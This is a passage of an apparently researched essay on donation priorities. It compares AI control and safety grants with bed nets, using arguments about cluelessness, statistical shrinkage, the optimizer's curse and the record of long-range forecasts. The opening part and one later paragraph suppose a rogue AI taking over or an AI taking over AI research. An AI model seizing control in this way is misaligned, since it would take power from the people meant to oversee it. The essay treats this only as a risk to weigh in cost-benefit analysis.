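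A donor could dismiss the first pair by denying that a rogue AI's future could be better than one run by benevolent humans. The third pair is harder to dismiss, because in it the benevolent future is worth six times as much as the rogue one and control work makes a rogue takeover less likely. But "anything else" is worse than both, so control work still does harm unless at least 37.5% of the probability it takes from the rogue future goes to the benevolent one. Making every change in probability a million times smaller, to suit a modest grant, wouldn't change whether any of the results is positive or negative.

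If we take the middle of every range, the net effect is about +0.0019, so someone who averages will fund the work. DiGiovanni rejects averaging because the evidence gives us no reason to weight the ranges evenly or in any other particular way. The argument against AI control therefore depends more on his refusal to average than on the numbers, which he says he pulled out of thin air. He argues that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges, but a range can also be too wide, and the model provides no way to check. Greaves and MacAskill think that no reasonable probability assignment puts the benefit of AI work as low as 0.001 lives per $100, let alone below zero. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

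### Do unknown effects cancel out?

MacAskill gives a standard reply to the worry that our acts cause small accidents that change who is born. Any act might do harm this way, but it might equally do more good than expected, so we can go back to the effects we can estimate. Some people extend this reply to everything we haven't thought of.

DiGiovanni objects that not knowing the direction of an effect doesn't make the good and bad possibilities equal. When we discover a new consideration, we should also change our view of those still undiscovered, and that breaks the symmetry between good and bad. In the comments on DiGiovanni's summary, Robi Rahman answered that this is good news, since we could then correct our estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni replied that the information we have points in several directions, and that the overall correction is unclear.

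Expecting future discoveries doesn't by itself refute cancellation. Someone can give a coin an even chance of landing heads while knowing that a hundred tosses would change their estimate. DiGiovanni's reply to Rahman is better because it relies on evidence we already have. We know of specific ways AI control work could help and specific ways it could backfire, and they aren't symmetric. Cancellation works for the effects of butterflies and traffic delays, but it doesn't settle a case like AI control.

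### Precise numbers and best guesses

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends giving a single probability even when the evidence is poor. In December 2017, knowing almost nothing about the politics involved, he put the chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro by the end of 2018 at 10%. None did, so his Brier score was 0.02. Brier scores measure squared error, so zero is perfect, and always answering 50% gives 0.5. His average across his forecasts was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Someone who used a wide set of probabilities instead would have had no basis for taking even some very favourable bets on these questions.

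His other complaint is that maximality lets any probability assignment, however implausible, block a ranking. A wide set of assignments can also be impossible to narrow. If someone starts with every possible view about a coin's bias, some of those views will barely change after any number of heads, so the estimates will still range from almost 0 to almost 1. Similarly, a donor could read many studies on child survival and population growth and still be unable to compare funding nets with doing nothing.

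DiGiovanni answers that Lewis assumes what he needs to prove. To say that precise numbers lead to better decisions, we have to average over some collection of past decisions, and choosing that collection already gives each kind of problem a precise weight. This reply is only partly convincing. Lewis's forecasts did well on questions that have since resolved, and we can see that without a theory of probability. But we can't tell from those scores whether the far future belongs in the same collection. The stubborn coin is also a real problem for imprecision, though a donor could avoid it by leaving the most stubborn views out of the set. Deciding which views to leave out takes judgement, which brings back some of the arbitrariness that DiGiovanni wants to avoid.

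Lewis agrees that there is a deep problem, but for him the problem is that a donor's estimate of the long-run effects of nets is fragile, meaning that a week of thought would probably change it. He concludes that effective altruists should spend more time on such questions and less on refining easier, less important estimates.

The AI-first donor could rely on a weaker claim, that our guess about whether AI grants help is slightly better than chance. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, that would be enough for AI grants to beat bed nets, as long as the possible harm is no larger than the possible benefit. Lewis thinks the claim is justified. People do better than chance at predicting hard political questions, and he sees predicting long-run effects as a harder problem of the same kind.

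DiGiovanni replies that nobody has ever checked a guess about total consequences. The evidence from political forecasting deserves some weight, but it's unclear how much, given our biases and the complexity of what we are trying to predict. If someone claims that their intuition about how much weight to give it is better than chance, the same doubt applies to that intuition.

Being right about the direction of the effects more often than not also isn't enough. If AI grants help 51% of the time, but the harm when they backfire is 5% larger than the benefit when they work, they do harm in expectation. Lewis's record is some evidence that informed guesses are better than chance, but it is weak evidence about differences as small as 51% versus 49%.

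DiGiovanni considers this and the normative premise the least settled parts of his argument. Nobody has said precisely what it would mean for a rough guess about total consequences to be good enough to act on. Until someone does, Lewis will follow such a guess unless there is reason to think it worthless, while DiGiovanni will set it aside unless there is reason to trust it.

### Money pumps

People who find some options incomparable can apparently be led, one permissible step at a time, into a sure loss. Suppose the donor in the earlier example has chosen the improved AI grant. Someone offers to exchange it for nets, and maximality permits this because neither is better. Someone then offers to exchange the nets for the plain AI grant, and maximality permits that too. The donor has given up 500 lives and gained nothing in return.

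Mogensen discusses a related case from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. A second bet pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if a person's probability for the claim ranges from below 40% to above 60%, each bet has a negative expected value at some probability in that range. Maximality then permits refusing the first bet and afterwards refusing the second.

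DiGiovanni replies that the money pump depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what lies ahead, not on what one has already turned down. A donor who rejects this principle can refuse the second exchange because it would leave them with a worse version of what they started with. He finds separability much less plausible than his normative premise. A related objection is that incomparability conflicts with attractive principles about deferring to better-informed judgement. He replies that such principles don't show which act has the better consequences.

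Philosophers will probably go on disagreeing about separability, since each side relies on a principle that seems obvious to it. But the dispute matters little for AI, because a successful money pump would show only that the donor needs a complete ranking, which need not put AI at the top. A donor who picks AI or nets arbitrarily and never switches also avoids the money pump.

### Everyday choices

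Greaves noticed that ordinary decisions have the structure of complex cluelessness. There are good reasons for and against taking a job, having a child or giving up caffeine, and no standard way to weigh them. Few people feel paralysed by this, and she suspects that something is wrong with those who do. She does not decide whether donors should be equally relaxed or whether something other than complex cluelessness troubles them.

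Halstead, a commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's “Maximal Cluelessness”* (Pablo, 2019), objected that the same reasoning would make him clueless about his own interests, yet he wasn't going to wander blindly into the road outside his hotel. Max Daniel replied that our own welfare is much easier to predict because it covers decades instead of millions of years, and because we can see when things go wrong and respond, for example by quitting a job we come to hate. Someone who saved a future dictator from drowning can't undo it. He added that our own welfare is also unlikely to depend on some bizarre consideration that nobody has thought of yet.

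DiGiovanni draws the line in a similar place, arguing that two acts become incomparable once the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The decision to cross a road depends little on such choices, because we understand how cars injure people and have long experience of avoiding them. We have no similar understanding or experience of the total good of the universe, and past judgements about it have often reversed. This distinction answers Halstead's example. It is harder to apply to a war or a major economic reform, where we understand some of the mechanisms and have a mixed record, and the theory sets no threshold for how much arbitrariness is too much.

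DiGiovanni's answer also protects everyday choices only when we judge them by everyday goals. He thinks we are probably clueless about which of any two acts has better total consequences, including whether pulling a child from a pond is better than not doing so. Chappell and Mogensen have both suggested that some acts are so obviously better than others that we should reject any argument to the contrary. DiGiovanni replies that we can't simply see which act is better in total, because that depends on adding up consequences we mostly can't picture. This is a good reply to someone who relies only on intuition about the total. But people may be surer that they should save the child than they are of his normative premise. They can then reject the premise or deny that the reason for saving the child depends on the total.

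Halstead also asked why uncertainty about nets should carry over to other causes. Daniel answered that many different acts slightly change the pace of technology, which has unknown effects on the risk of extinction. He made exceptions for avoiding human extinction and for building up resources for longtermist goals, because he thought some actions of each kind do good in expectation. But he saw no valid argument from consequences alone for favoring nets over Make-A-Wish. In 2023 he still made both exceptions, though he added that a particular attempt to prevent extinction could backfire.

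In Daniel's view, cluelessness favors putting AI first because it removes the impartial case for bed nets but not the case for preventing extinction. To use this argument, a donor has to find AI grants that withstand the objections in DiGiovanni's model, including the possibility that a grant that averts a rogue takeover mostly makes something worse more likely.

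## How expected value falls as predictions become less precise

A donor who sides with Lewis and accepts a single best estimate of what an AI grant achieves still has to decide how far to believe it. A large trial and a quick guess can produce the same number, but only the trial should change anyone's mind by much. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which means moving an estimate towards what they expected beforehand, and further the noisier the estimate is.

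### The pull towards the prior

Let *u* be the true value of a gift. Before seeing any estimate, the donor thinks *u* is as likely to be negative as positive, and describes that belief with a bell curve that has a mean of zero and a variance of τ². This is the prior. An analyst then produces an estimate *s*, which equals *u* plus an error with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The most probable value of *u* is the one that fits both the prior and the estimate best, which means the one that minimises

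u²/τ² + (s − u)²/σ²

The minimum lies where u/τ² = (s − u)/σ². Solving for *u* gives

updated expectation = s × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With bell curves, the most probable value is also the expected value, so the donor should use it. It is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted in proportion to its precision. Zero is a sensible centre for the prior if the action is picked at random. If it comes from a list that experts have already screened, the prior should be centred higher, and the formula then pulls the estimate towards that higher figure.

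Suppose the prior has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1, and the estimate is 10.

| Standard deviation of the error | Updated expectation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky used this formula, with mathematics worked out by Dario Amodei, to criticize a common way of choosing charities. People multiply several rough guesses, admit that the result is unreliable, and use it anyway because it is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky replied that even an unbiased estimate has to shrink, and that a very rough one should shrink almost to nothing.

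His everyday example is a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the old one more. The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's overall average, to every beer. Under the same rule, the new restaurant scores 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

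Karnofsky objected to treating the output of a rough formula as the expected value, not to expected value as a goal. He also admitted that he couldn't write down the right prior for charities, and that he trusted his intuitions more than any formal version of them. His method is therefore hard to check, because two donors with different intuitions will shrink the same estimate by different amounts.

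### Why the option that looks best disappoints

Shrinkage matters most to people who rank many options and pick the top one, because the highest estimate tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In an example of theirs, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 and gets zero, even though none of the individual estimates is biased. Similarly, a firm that wins a building contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated its costs.

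The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate may still be choosing well, even though they expect too much from it. This holds when all the estimates are equally noisy, because shrinking them to correct for noise then lowers them in proportion and keeps their order. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the order.

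In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities. Their true effects averaged zero lives saved per $1 million, with a standard deviation of 100. When every estimate had an error of 50 lives, the top-ranked charity's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. titotal then raised the error to 200 lives for half the charities, to represent speculative ones. These were no better than the others on average, but a speculative charity ranked first 93% of the time. Funding the top-ranked well-evidenced charity saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the top-ranked charity overall.

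The shrinkage formula corrects the ranking by giving the well-evidenced charities a weight of 100² / (100² + 50²), or 0.8, and the speculative ones a weight of 0.2. A speculative charity then needs four times the score of a well-evidenced one to tie with it.

If the donor can't tell which charities are speculative, a higher score can imply a smaller true effect. With titotal's numbers, a score of 225 implies a true effect of about 86 lives, but a score of 350 implies about 80, because a score that high nearly always comes from a noisy estimate. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites work by Denrell and Liu on this pattern and worries that it applies when people compare AI safety research with cash transfers.

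The worry is fair, but the weight the formula gives an estimate depends on the ratio of the error to the true spread in the grants' value, not on the error alone. If the value of AI grants varies a hundred times as much as that of health grants, and estimates of it are a hundred times as noisy, both estimates deserve the same weight. An AI-first donor can plausibly argue that the true spread for AI grants is enormous, since a grant that helped prevent extinction would do more good than any health grant.

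Nobody can measure either spread for AI, because nobody sees the true effects. titotal lists this among the obstacles to correcting for the optimizer's curse and warns that a clumsy correction could make the estimates worse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) likewise argues that the proposed Bayesian fixes are often unrealistic. GiveWell makes no general correction, but it multiplies the trial result for deworming by 0.13 because the evidence for higher incomes comes mostly from follow-ups to one experiment.

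### Noise that grows with time

There is some evidence on how predictions get worse as they reach further ahead. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, extended the shrinkage formula to use it. In his model the donor receives a separate estimate of a gift's benefit in every future year *t*. The error variance f(t) grows with *t*, while the prior variance stays at τ². The estimate for year *t* therefore gets a weight of

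1 / (1 + f(t)/τ²)

Webb's donor cares as much about people in the year 3000 as about people today, but acts as if the future people matter less, because the evidence about them is worse.

He compares two projects. Bed nets produce 100 years of healthy life annually for 70 years. A long-term project produces nothing for 200 years, then 50 healthy years annually until year 1,000. At face value, the long-term project produces 40,000 healthy years and the bed nets 7,000. Whether the long-term project is still better after shrinkage depends on how fast the noise grows. A benefit that lasts forever still has infinite expected value if the error variance rises in proportion to time or more slowly, but its expected value is finite if the variance rises as any higher power of time.

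In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, David Rhys Bernard estimated the growth rate using eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash transfers in Colombia, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. Researchers had followed the participants for 5 to 20 years, so Bernard could predict the later effects from the earlier data and compare his predictions with the measured results.

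His predictions came from the surrogate index, a statistical method for estimating long-term effects before they can be observed, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues developed in *The Surrogate Index* (2025). Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain it with a cash transfer to the parents of eight-year-olds. In their example, researchers want to know whether the money helps the children finish high school at 18, but have data only up to age 10.

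1. They take a separate dataset that follows other children to 18, and work out how enrolment, test scores and height at age 10 predict graduation.
2. They use that relationship to predict graduation for each child in the trial.
3. They compare the average prediction for families who received the money with the average for families who didn't.

The method assumes that the early measurements capture every way the money affects graduation. If the transfer also improves social skills, which nobody measured, the prediction misses that benefit. Across nine trials, the method underestimated positive long-run effects by about 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome.

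Bernard corrected for this bias in his eight trials and squared the remaining errors. He then compared predictions of the same outcome made at different times, such as the effect of deworming on income after ten years, predicted first from two years of data and then from six. Otherwise, researchers might have happened to pick easier questions for the longer horizons, which would hide the growth in noise.

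The squared error rose by about 0.0009 a year, roughly in a straight line. The true effects in the trials had a variance of 0.054, and Bernard used that figure for the prior. Dividing one by the other gives about 60 years, or 62 with unrounded figures, so the weight on year *t* is approximately

1 / (1 + t/62)

The weight falls to 10% after 561 years and to 1% after 6,168. Bernard's introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years, but his full results table and stated inputs both agree with the lower figures. The higher ones appear to be left over from an earlier calculation.

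At this rate, Webb's nets are worth about 4,700 healthy years and his long-term project about 4,400, even though the project's face value is nearly six times that of the nets.

### What a billion years is worth

The weights over *N* years add up to 62 × ln(1 + N/62). A constant benefit that lasts a billion years therefore counts as roughly 1,000 years at full weight. That is a millionth of its unweighted value, but still about 60 times as much as the first 20 years, which count as 17. Every tenfold increase in the length of the future adds only about 143 years at full weight.

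Bernard's weights greatly reduce AI's lead in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, the more cautious of their figures. The estimate covers a million years, which count as about 600 after weighting, so $100 of AI work saves 0.06 lives instead of 100. That is 2.4 times as many as $100 spent on nets saves, down from 4,000 times.

Bernard also tried faster and slower growth in noise. The last two columns below apply his rates to the restricted estimate.

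| How the noise grows | Years until the weight is 10% | A million years counts as | AI work compared with nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard's preferred estimate | 561 | 600 years | 2.4 times as good |
| Without comparing predictions of the same outcome | 187 | 220 years | 0.9 times |
| Top of the 95% range for that second estimate | 84 | 110 years | 0.4 times |
| At an increasing rate | 68 | 38 years | 0.15 times |
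| At a decreasing rate | 13,276 | 16,500 years | 66 times |

AI work comes out ahead in two of the five rows, and by a large margin only in the last. The trials don't rule out any of the five rows.

Discounting for time matters much less under Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future people. Even if all of them lived a billion years from now, where the preferred weight is about 0.00000006, $100 of AI work would still save about 60,000 lives after discounting. To reject that estimate, a donor would have to doubt the claimed size of the benefit as well as discount it for time.

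### When a larger claim counts for less

In Webb's model, noise depends on time but not on how much good someone claims a project will do. Karnofsky considered a case in which the error grows with the claim. Someone estimates that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so the error has a standard deviation of X. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives

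X / (X² + 1)

The updated value peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and then falls, to about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100. With more precise estimates, the peak is higher and comes at a larger claim, but the value still falls after it. If the error is a tenth of the claim, the updated value rises to 5 at a claim of 10 and then falls towards zero.

Karnofsky applied this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. Someone who follows expected value literally has to pay, because a large enough number of victims outweighs any doubt about the threat. Under Karnofsky's formula, a threat against 100 people deserves less attention than a threat against one, and the stranger's threat deserves almost none.

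The same formula would sharply lower the value of AI work. If the good that nets do is one unit, and the prior's standard deviation is also one unit, the restricted estimate puts AI work at 4,000 units. If the error in that estimate is also 4,000 units, the formula makes AI work worth a four-thousandth as much as nets. The main estimate, with an error as large as the estimate itself, makes it worth far less than that.

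But this prior is much too confident. On a bell curve that narrow, a gift ten times as good as nets is a ten-standard-deviation event, which is close to impossible. Actual charities vary far more. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, David Barry said he understood GiveWell to believe that the middle 95% of charities treating a single parasitic disease differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

Extreme values are extraordinarily rare under a bell-curve prior, which has thin tails, and much less rare under a heavy-tailed one. If the error has a fixed standard deviation of 2 and the estimate is 100, a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks the estimate to 20. A heavy-tailed prior, under which outcomes ten times as large are only a thousand times as rare, leaves it above 99, because a huge effect is then more plausible than a huge error, while the reverse is true under the bell curve.

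Many estimates are better described as accurate to within some factor than to within some fixed amount. For these, the formula can be applied to the logarithm of the value. Suppose the donor's prior is that AI work is typically as good as nets, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and that Greaves and MacAskill's calculation has a standard deviation of a factor of 1,000. The weight on the calculation is then 1 / (1 + 3²), or 0.1, and the updated typical value is the claimed multiple of nets' value raised to the power 0.1.

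| Claim | Face value, compared with nets | Updated median | Updated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted estimate | 4,000 times | 2.3 times | 25 times |
| Main estimate | 40 trillion times | 23 times | 250 times |

The averages are higher because the remaining uncertainty has a long upper tail, and maximising expected value means using the average. Here, a larger claimed effect always gives a larger expected value, though one far below the claim itself. In the simple model of two causes, AI needs a lead of 190 times to receive nearly all the money. These made-up inputs would justify giving AI most of the money on the restricted estimate and nearly all of it on the main one.

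Even if the prior has heavy tails, how far a large estimate should raise expected value depends largely on how easily a worthless option could have produced it. When the error is as large as the estimate, zero is always one standard deviation away. A larger estimate then implies a rarer effect, but a mistake remains just as likely, so the updated value falls back towards the prior. When the error is instead a factor of 1,000, the main estimate would have to be more than four standard deviations too high for AI work to be no better than nets.

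A mugger can name any number he likes, so the first description fits him. Greaves and MacAskill multiplied several inputs that could each be wrong by some factor. That is closer to the second description, but only if AI work helps at all, because logarithms can't represent harm. Toby Ord made a related objection to Karnofsky in 2011, noting that even health programmes don't follow a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve), partly because some of them do harm. An AI-first donor who wants the gentler kind of shrinkage therefore first has to be confident that AI work helps.

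The donor could also object that Greaves and MacAskill have already been cautious, since their figure for the risk of catastrophe is a fiftieth of the researchers' median. Shrinking the estimate further might count the same doubt twice. But Karnofsky distrusted cuts like this because people choose them without asking how noisy the estimate is or how far it lies from the prior. A fiftyfold cut is small compared with a thousandfold error. It also applies to only one input, and at least one other input has less support.

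### How far to trust a rate from development trials

Bernard's central estimate is based on little data. The 95% range for the yearly growth in squared error runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so we can't rule out that noise doesn't grow at all, in which case a million years would count in full. Nor can we tell from the trials whether the growth follows a straight line or a gentle curve, and that difference changes the results more than anything else in his table. Bernard calls the assumption that the line continues "heroic". His longest trial covers 20 years, while the weight takes about 560 years to fall to 10%.

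Bernard's assumption that the prior variance is constant may matter even more. It implies that a random action is as likely to make a big difference in year 10,000 as in year 10. If the variance instead started at 0.054 and grew by 0.0009 a year, as the noise does, the weight would never fall below a half, and a billion years would count as 500 million years at full weight instead of 1,000 years. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the study, called this a crucial consideration. In one version of his comment, he argues that the prior variance grows as fast as the noise, so the donor doesn't discount later years at all. In another, he argues that it shrinks, because an action can surely change more in 10 years than in 10 million, and the weight then falls to 10% within a century.

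The second answer seems better for most actions, since their effects fade. It is less convincing for preventing extinction, which would make as much difference in year 10,000 as in year 100 if nothing else had killed everyone in between. Tarsney models that possibility with a rate at which later events cancel an action's effects.

Separate predictions for each year are also a poor fit for extinction. A donor who is wrong about whether a grant prevents extinction this century is wrong about all later centuries in the same way, so the noise would be very large at the start and hardly grow. If the right weight for the whole estimate were a constant 1%, AI work would still be 40 times as good as nets on the restricted estimate. Webb accepts that his model is poorly suited to projects that try to move the world into a lasting state, the kind most longtermists favour.

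Development trials have the advantage of measuring the difference a programme makes, which is what a donor needs to predict, whereas most track records of human forecasters cover only predictions of what would happen. But researchers may have chosen to follow up the programmes whose effects looked likely to last, which would make the future seem more predictable than it is. The surrogate index also needs a second dataset that includes long-run outcomes. Economists can use records of thousands of children's test scores and later graduation, but no such dataset links safety research in one decade to the survival of civilisation in the next.

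Bernard also assumes that a prediction zero years ahead has no error. That is reasonable for a trial that has just measured its participants, but an AI grant is hard to evaluate from the day it is made. Suppose the noise in predictions of the grant's effects starts at nine times the prior variance, so that even the first year gets a weight of 10%, and then grows at Bernard's rate. A million years would count as about 460 full years instead of 600, and AI work would be 1.8 times as good as nets instead of 2.4. Heavy noise at the start therefore weakens the long-run case surprisingly little. The rate at which the noise grows matters much more, and the trials provide little evidence about that rate for AI.

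## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Track records in forecasting politics and technology are closer to the subject of AI than development trials are, but few extend beyond ten years.

### Politics over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the accuracy of political forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts reached up to 25 years ahead, so he could score the last of them only in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some specialists and the rest well-educated generalists. They estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

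The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) for their forecasts and for two simple rules. One rule always predicts no change, and the other assigns every country a probability of change equal to the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 here, half of what it scores on the scale Lewis used.

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
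|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, average frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, average frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders, no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

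The nuclear specialists did well. Over 25 years they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006.

Specialists were no better than generalists at forecasting borders, and accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead. Both groups' errors were about a third smaller than the average-frequency rule's over 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth smaller over 25.

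Some people can predict some things 25 years ahead. But the nuclear result depends on just three countries that changed status, and Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Extending the trend in the errors, they project that nuclear specialists would still beat a constant answer of 50% after 100 years, while border forecasts would be no better than that answer soon after 50 years. Beating a constant 50% is easy when events are rare. If something happens a tenth of the time, answering 10% every time gives an error score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%.

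The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Specialists said 5% on average and generalists 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists, at 0.85 against 0.73. This makes it harder to judge the risk of an AI catastrophe by asking people with good records, because those who dismiss a rare disaster score best until it happens.

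### Technology over 10 years and more

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two significantly affected accuracy. Forecasts did better when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered short rather than long horizons. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* quotes the same paper as saying that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses.

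Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later ran a larger study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) took predictions at least ten years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from population to spaceflight. Her team could determine the outcomes of 435 of them. These forecasts succeeded 34% of the time at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years. All three groups beat uninformed guesses, and their success rates did not differ significantly.

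Mullins generally counted a forecast as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, while a 30-year forecast could be off by nine. Equal success rates after the first decade therefore mean that the error in years keeps growing.

Success also depended on the method. Quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time and expert opinion 16%, though nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That report was hard to score because its forecasts could be vague. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942. Open Philanthropy's own review of long-range forecasting found that such vagueness is common and that the data needed to check an old forecast may no longer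 exist.

Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than those about most other fields. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Judges rated fewer than half of all the predictions as good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why. The steady growth of computing power may have made these forecasts easier, and if so, it should help AI forecasters too.

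### The record on AI

The 2022 tournament that asked superforecasters and experts about extinction also had questions about nearer events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

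The same improvement in language models probably caused all four of these large errors, so they weren't independent. They also don't show that forecasters are too cautious about technology in general. The same people expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 30 to 60 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

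Forecasts made a year ahead by people who follow AI closely have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers forecasts from 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field and worried about AI catastrophe.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts' score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
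| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software problems solved | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer-use tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity tasks completed | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were good at predicting AI's test scores and much worse at predicting what AI would do in the world. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the danger that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

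The 2026 forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress again. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared a wider range of forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI researchers and he himself had also underestimated it, and that the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Developments the company heads promised in six months tended to take six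 to 18 months.

Some of the boldest forecasters predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

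Together, these results are a reason to expect AI to advance faster than the median forecaster predicts. They strengthen the case for acting soon, but they don't show how much good acting would do.

### Whether, when and what difference

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AGI may have been right about what would happen but wrong about the timing. She correctly predicted that growth in computing power would drive AI progress, but her central date for AGI was in the 2050s, which is about twenty years too late according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. It is too early to check that date, and some experts would still defend it. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance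 that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement around 2050 if it happens.

A donor needs to know how a grant would change the outcome, and an accurate forecast of the outcome helps little with that, as an example from Tetlock and colleagues shows. Suppose that in 1997 one forecaster gave North Korea's regime a 20% chance of surviving ten years and a 90% chance of building nuclear weapons if it survived. Another gave it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of building them if it did. Both put the chance of a nuclear North Korea at 18%, so both get the same score. Now suppose that foreign aid would guarantee the regime's survival and change nothing else. The first forecaster should expect the aid to raise the chance of a nuclear North Korea from 18% to 90%, and the second from 18% to 20%.

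Even forecasters who disagree about the outcome because they disagree about an intervention are hard to tell apart by their scores. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is luck, and only the second reflects the forecaster's mistake. Suppose a safety programme lowers the chance of some accident from 5% to 4%. One forecaster knows this and says 4%, while another thinks the programme is useless and says 5%. Their scores differ by 0.0001 on average, but on any one question luck typically shifts the difference by about 40 times that amount. Telling the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence would take about 6,000 independent questions like this one. If $1 billion of AI work lowers a 5% risk of extinction by 0.0022 percentage points, just enough to match bed nets, it would take more than a billion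 such questions to tell a forecaster who knows this from one who thinks the work is useless.

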